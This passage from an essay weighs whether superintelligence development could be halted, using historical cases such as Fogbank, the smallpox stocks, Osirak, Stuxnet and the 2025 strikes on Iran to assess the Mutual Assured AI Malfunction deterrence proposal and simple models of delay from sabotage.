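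Fogbank shows that practical knowledge can disappear within about 20 years, even in a rich organisation that still wants the product, but also that such an organisation can recover it quickly. GAO blames much of the delay on poor management and notes that the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matches the delay in delivering the warhead. The loss of skill alone therefore probably delayed the warhead by less than a year, though the government had a pilot plant, plenty of money and old Fogbank to compare with the new.

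### Horsepox and the last smallpox stocks

Written information mattered more in a case from biology. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, hold the only known stocks of variola, the virus that causes it. WHO's member states have repeatedly agreed that the laboratories should destroy these stocks, but have kept postponing the date.

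In January 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. It wanted to test horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. Noyce and Evans, who carried out the experiments, acknowledge in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that similar work could produce variola, the smallpox virus, so locking up the known stocks no longer guarantees that smallpox will stay extinct. But they say the work is still difficult. It takes advanced training, scarce facilities and "insider knowledge", because published methods leave out details that experts already know. Even though the genetic sequence is written down, much of the skill needed to use it is tacit.

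People were already disagreeing about whether to destroy the stocks before anyone made horsepox. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* (2011) accepts that scientists could re-create the virus, which might make destroying it pointless. It still favours destruction, because if the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that a new case of smallpox was deliberate. Grant's *Researchers* describes three scientists who argued in 2014 that the laboratories should keep the virus, because the possibility of re-creating it made more vaccine research necessary.

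According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), its advisers had concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had grown, and the horsepox result brought this "to the forefront". In 2018 most of the advisory committee thought that scientists no longer needed live virus for new vaccine work, but most also thought they still needed it to develop antiviral drugs. WHO forbids attempts to make live variola from DNA, and only the two official laboratories may hold more than 20% of its genome. The American laboratory still had its stock when WHO inspected it in spring 2026.

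The history of the stocks also shows how hard it is to prove that every copy is gone. In January 2014, WHO staff and other witnesses watched South Africa destroy its fragments of variola DNA. Five months later, workers at an American facility found 16 forgotten, decades-old vials. Six of them held live variola, including a previously unknown strain. Watching a known stock being destroyed doesn't prove that no others exist, and a disk holding a copy of an AI is much easier to overlook than a vial of virus.

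### How much of AI development is tacit

AI developers write down far more of their work than bomb builders did. The training code, settings and data are all files, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge that includes "computer files". Unlike a machinist who has to shape plutonium, a competent engineer with the complete files and the same chips could probably repeat a training run without understanding every choice behind it.

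The files don't include everything, though. Someone has to notice that a run is going wrong, guess why, and decide whether to restart it from an earlier checkpoint. Researchers also develop a sense of which small experiments will still work at a larger scale. For example, when Meta trained OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. But Meta published the engineers' logbook, so the next team could read about problems Meta had to work out for itself.

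DeepSeek matched o1-preview in four months without seeing OpenAI's code, which suggests that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier between experienced teams, though it may be a strong one for a newcomer. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between a newcomer and a leading company comes from skill and how much comes from money and chips.

AI researchers would also take a long time to lose their skills, because they can practise on systems that nobody wants to ban. An engineer who trains a model to forecast the weather uses many of the skills needed to train a language model, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave those skills in use.

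AI systems that do AI research further weaken the argument about forgetting. If a model learns an experienced researcher's judgement, anyone who has the model's weights can copy that judgement, even after the researcher dies. But if governments managed to destroy all such models, human researchers who had relied on them for years might find, like the makers of Fogbank, that they no longer knew how to do some of the work.

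### Osirak

Governments have often tried to stop a rival's nuclear programme by attacking it. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq did not have a real weapons programme at the time and was only drifting towards one. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. That was technically harder, but it had much stronger political support, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb by 1991. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. (Some of Hamza's other claims about Iraqi weapons proved false.)

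In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann give more weight to the delay. Iraq lost the reactor, France never rebuilt it, and the new route to a bomb was slow. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Iraq still had not made enough material for one weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The disagreement is mostly about what Iraq would have done without the raid. Suppose it would have committed to a bomb in 1986 and taken six years to build one with the reactor, finishing in 1992. If the raid made Iraq commit in 1981 but forced it onto a route that took 11 years, it would also have finished in 1992. Changing any of these invented numbers by a few years could make the raid look like a great success or a serious mistake. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about Iraqi intentions makes a late start without the raid plausible, so I would not count Osirak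 as a clear case of delay.

The secret programme also shows how much an attacker can miss. When the 1991 air campaign began, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. After the war, United Nations inspectors found more than 20. Inspectors with the right to search the country ended the programme, which bombing had failed to end over the previous ten years.

A single strike may have been enough to stop Syria from rebuilding. Israel destroyed a reactor there in September 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. But North Korea had helped build the first one, and civil war broke out in Syria less than four years after the strike, so it is hard to tell how much the strike itself achieved.

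### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing how fast they spun while showing the operators normal readings. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time.

The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials privately estimated the Stuxnet worm had set back Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka was much more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), because Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing. Once security companies had published their analyses of the worm, Iran could also look for it and repair the weaknesses it had used.

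In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States joined the attack, dropping its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain. Official estimates of the damage differed widely.

| Source | Date | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked, preliminary) | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
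| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | June 2025 | Iran could resume some enrichment within months |
| CIA | June 2025 | Several key sites would take years to rebuild |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| US National Security Strategy | November 2025 | Programme "significantly degraded"; no length given |

Some of these estimates are compatible, because rebuilding every plant takes much longer than getting a few centrifuges running. The officials also had different reasons to make the strikes look effective or ineffective.

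Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Inspectors lost track of it after the strikes. Like an AI model's weights, the uranium took years and huge plants to produce but is easy to move, in this case by truck, and whoever has it can skip most of the enrichment work.

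The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so nobody will learn how quickly it would have recovered from the first attack. The second attack shows that the two governments did not think the first was enough.

### Deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat of such attacks to deter each other from seeking superintelligence. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear deterrence doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

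Hendrycks and colleagues consider a country that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The country is in danger if the rival loses control of the system, but also if the rival keeps control, because it could then dominate everyone else. The country therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project. They argue that if every government understands this, none will expect to finish such a project, so none will start. They think the major powers are already roughly in this position.

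The attacks could start with spying and move on to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues expect missiles would probably be unnecessary.

This proposal targets premise 3, that other people want to build a superintelligence, so it doesn't require destroying every copy or making anyone forget the method. Suppose a project costs 100 units and has an even chance of producing something worth 300. The expected return is 150, so a government goes ahead. If a rival would wreck the project with probability s, the expected return falls to 150(1 − s), and the project is no longer worthwhile if s is above about 33%. If success would be worth 3,000 units, s has to be above about 93%.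 The threat is therefore least effective against a government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance, the kind Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter.

#### Detecting a dangerous project

A government can't respond to a project it doesn't know about, and it can't tell from a data centre's existence how close the owner is to superintelligence. The owner may not know either, as when GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than its developer, Z.ai, expected.

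Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, because at most of them one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough. The threat of sabotage would also give governments leverage to demand inspections. In future, an AI might inspect a rival's code and report only whether the project complied, without revealing secrets.

Spying probably would reveal a great deal, but the evidence would still be ambiguous. Suppose that one large project in 50 is really about to produce a superintelligence, that spies correctly identify 90% of those, and that they wrongly raise the alarm about 10% of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

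0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16%.

A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong in about five cases out of six, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late, especially if the last stage took only weeks.

#### Hidden and buried sites

A country could also protect its project by putting the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues say this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips would be difficult, and adding more later would be even harder. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it after it was finished.

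This is a good answer as long as superintelligence needs the largest data centre in the world. Iran buried an enrichment plant at Fordow, but an enrichment plant is much smaller than such a data centre and uses far less power. The answer gets weaker as better methods reduce the number of chips a project needs, or if developers learn to spread training over many ordinary sites. It doesn't apply to a lone researcher with a few chips, whom no government would know to threaten.

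#### Escalation

An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between countries with nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor without much fear that Iraq would destroy Israel in return, but the United States and China could not attack each other so safely.

To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, put data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberattacks so they don't need missiles. Inspections would help governments distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

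Hidden sabotage is less likely to start a war because the victim may blame a failed training run on bad luck. But a victim who doesn't know about the sabotage won't be deterred and will simply try again. An open threat deters better but is also more provocative. Davidson's worry about Plan A also applies here, since a government that expects retaliation against its own data centres may decide not to attack when the time comes. Barnett is somewhat more hopeful about enforcing an agreement, because leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably also act against a country that cheated.

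Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want governments to use it to develop inspections that would later let them build more capable AI without provoking an attack.

### One attack or many

A single attack delays a project for as long as it takes to replace what was destroyed. Repeated attacks can delay it much longer, because each may come before the project has recovered from the last.

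Suppose that a rebuild takes W years of uninterrupted work, that attacks come at random at an average rate of λ per year, and that each attack sends the project back to the beginning. The chance of getting through W years without an attack is e^(−λW), and the average time to finish is

(e^(λW) − 1) / λ.

| Uninterrupted work needed | No attacks | One attack a year on average | Two attacks a year on average |
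|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 6.4 years | 27 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |

Two attacks a year can delay a rebuild by a generation if the work takes two years, but by only about four months if better methods cut the work to six months. Sabotage therefore works best early on, and has to become more frequent as rebuilding gets easier.

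The assumption that every attack destroys all the progress overstates what attacks achieve. A developer that keeps its checkpoints and code in several places loses only the time it takes to find more chips. Targets also respond to attacks. Iraq hid its programme after Osirak, and when sabotage cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time.

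Someone can destroy one system in a moment of alarm, but repeated sabotage also requires a government with spies, new methods of attack and the political support to continue for as long as the danger lasts. Against a superpower, such a campaign might be hard to distinguish from a war.

Iran went without a bomb through more than 15 years of cyberattacks, assassinations and bombing. Sabotage is probably not the only reason, because American intelligence agencies judged as late as March 2025 that Iran was not building one. Negotiation also set the programme back considerably. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspections. By American estimates, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The deal also had to be maintained, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, the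 year after the United States left.
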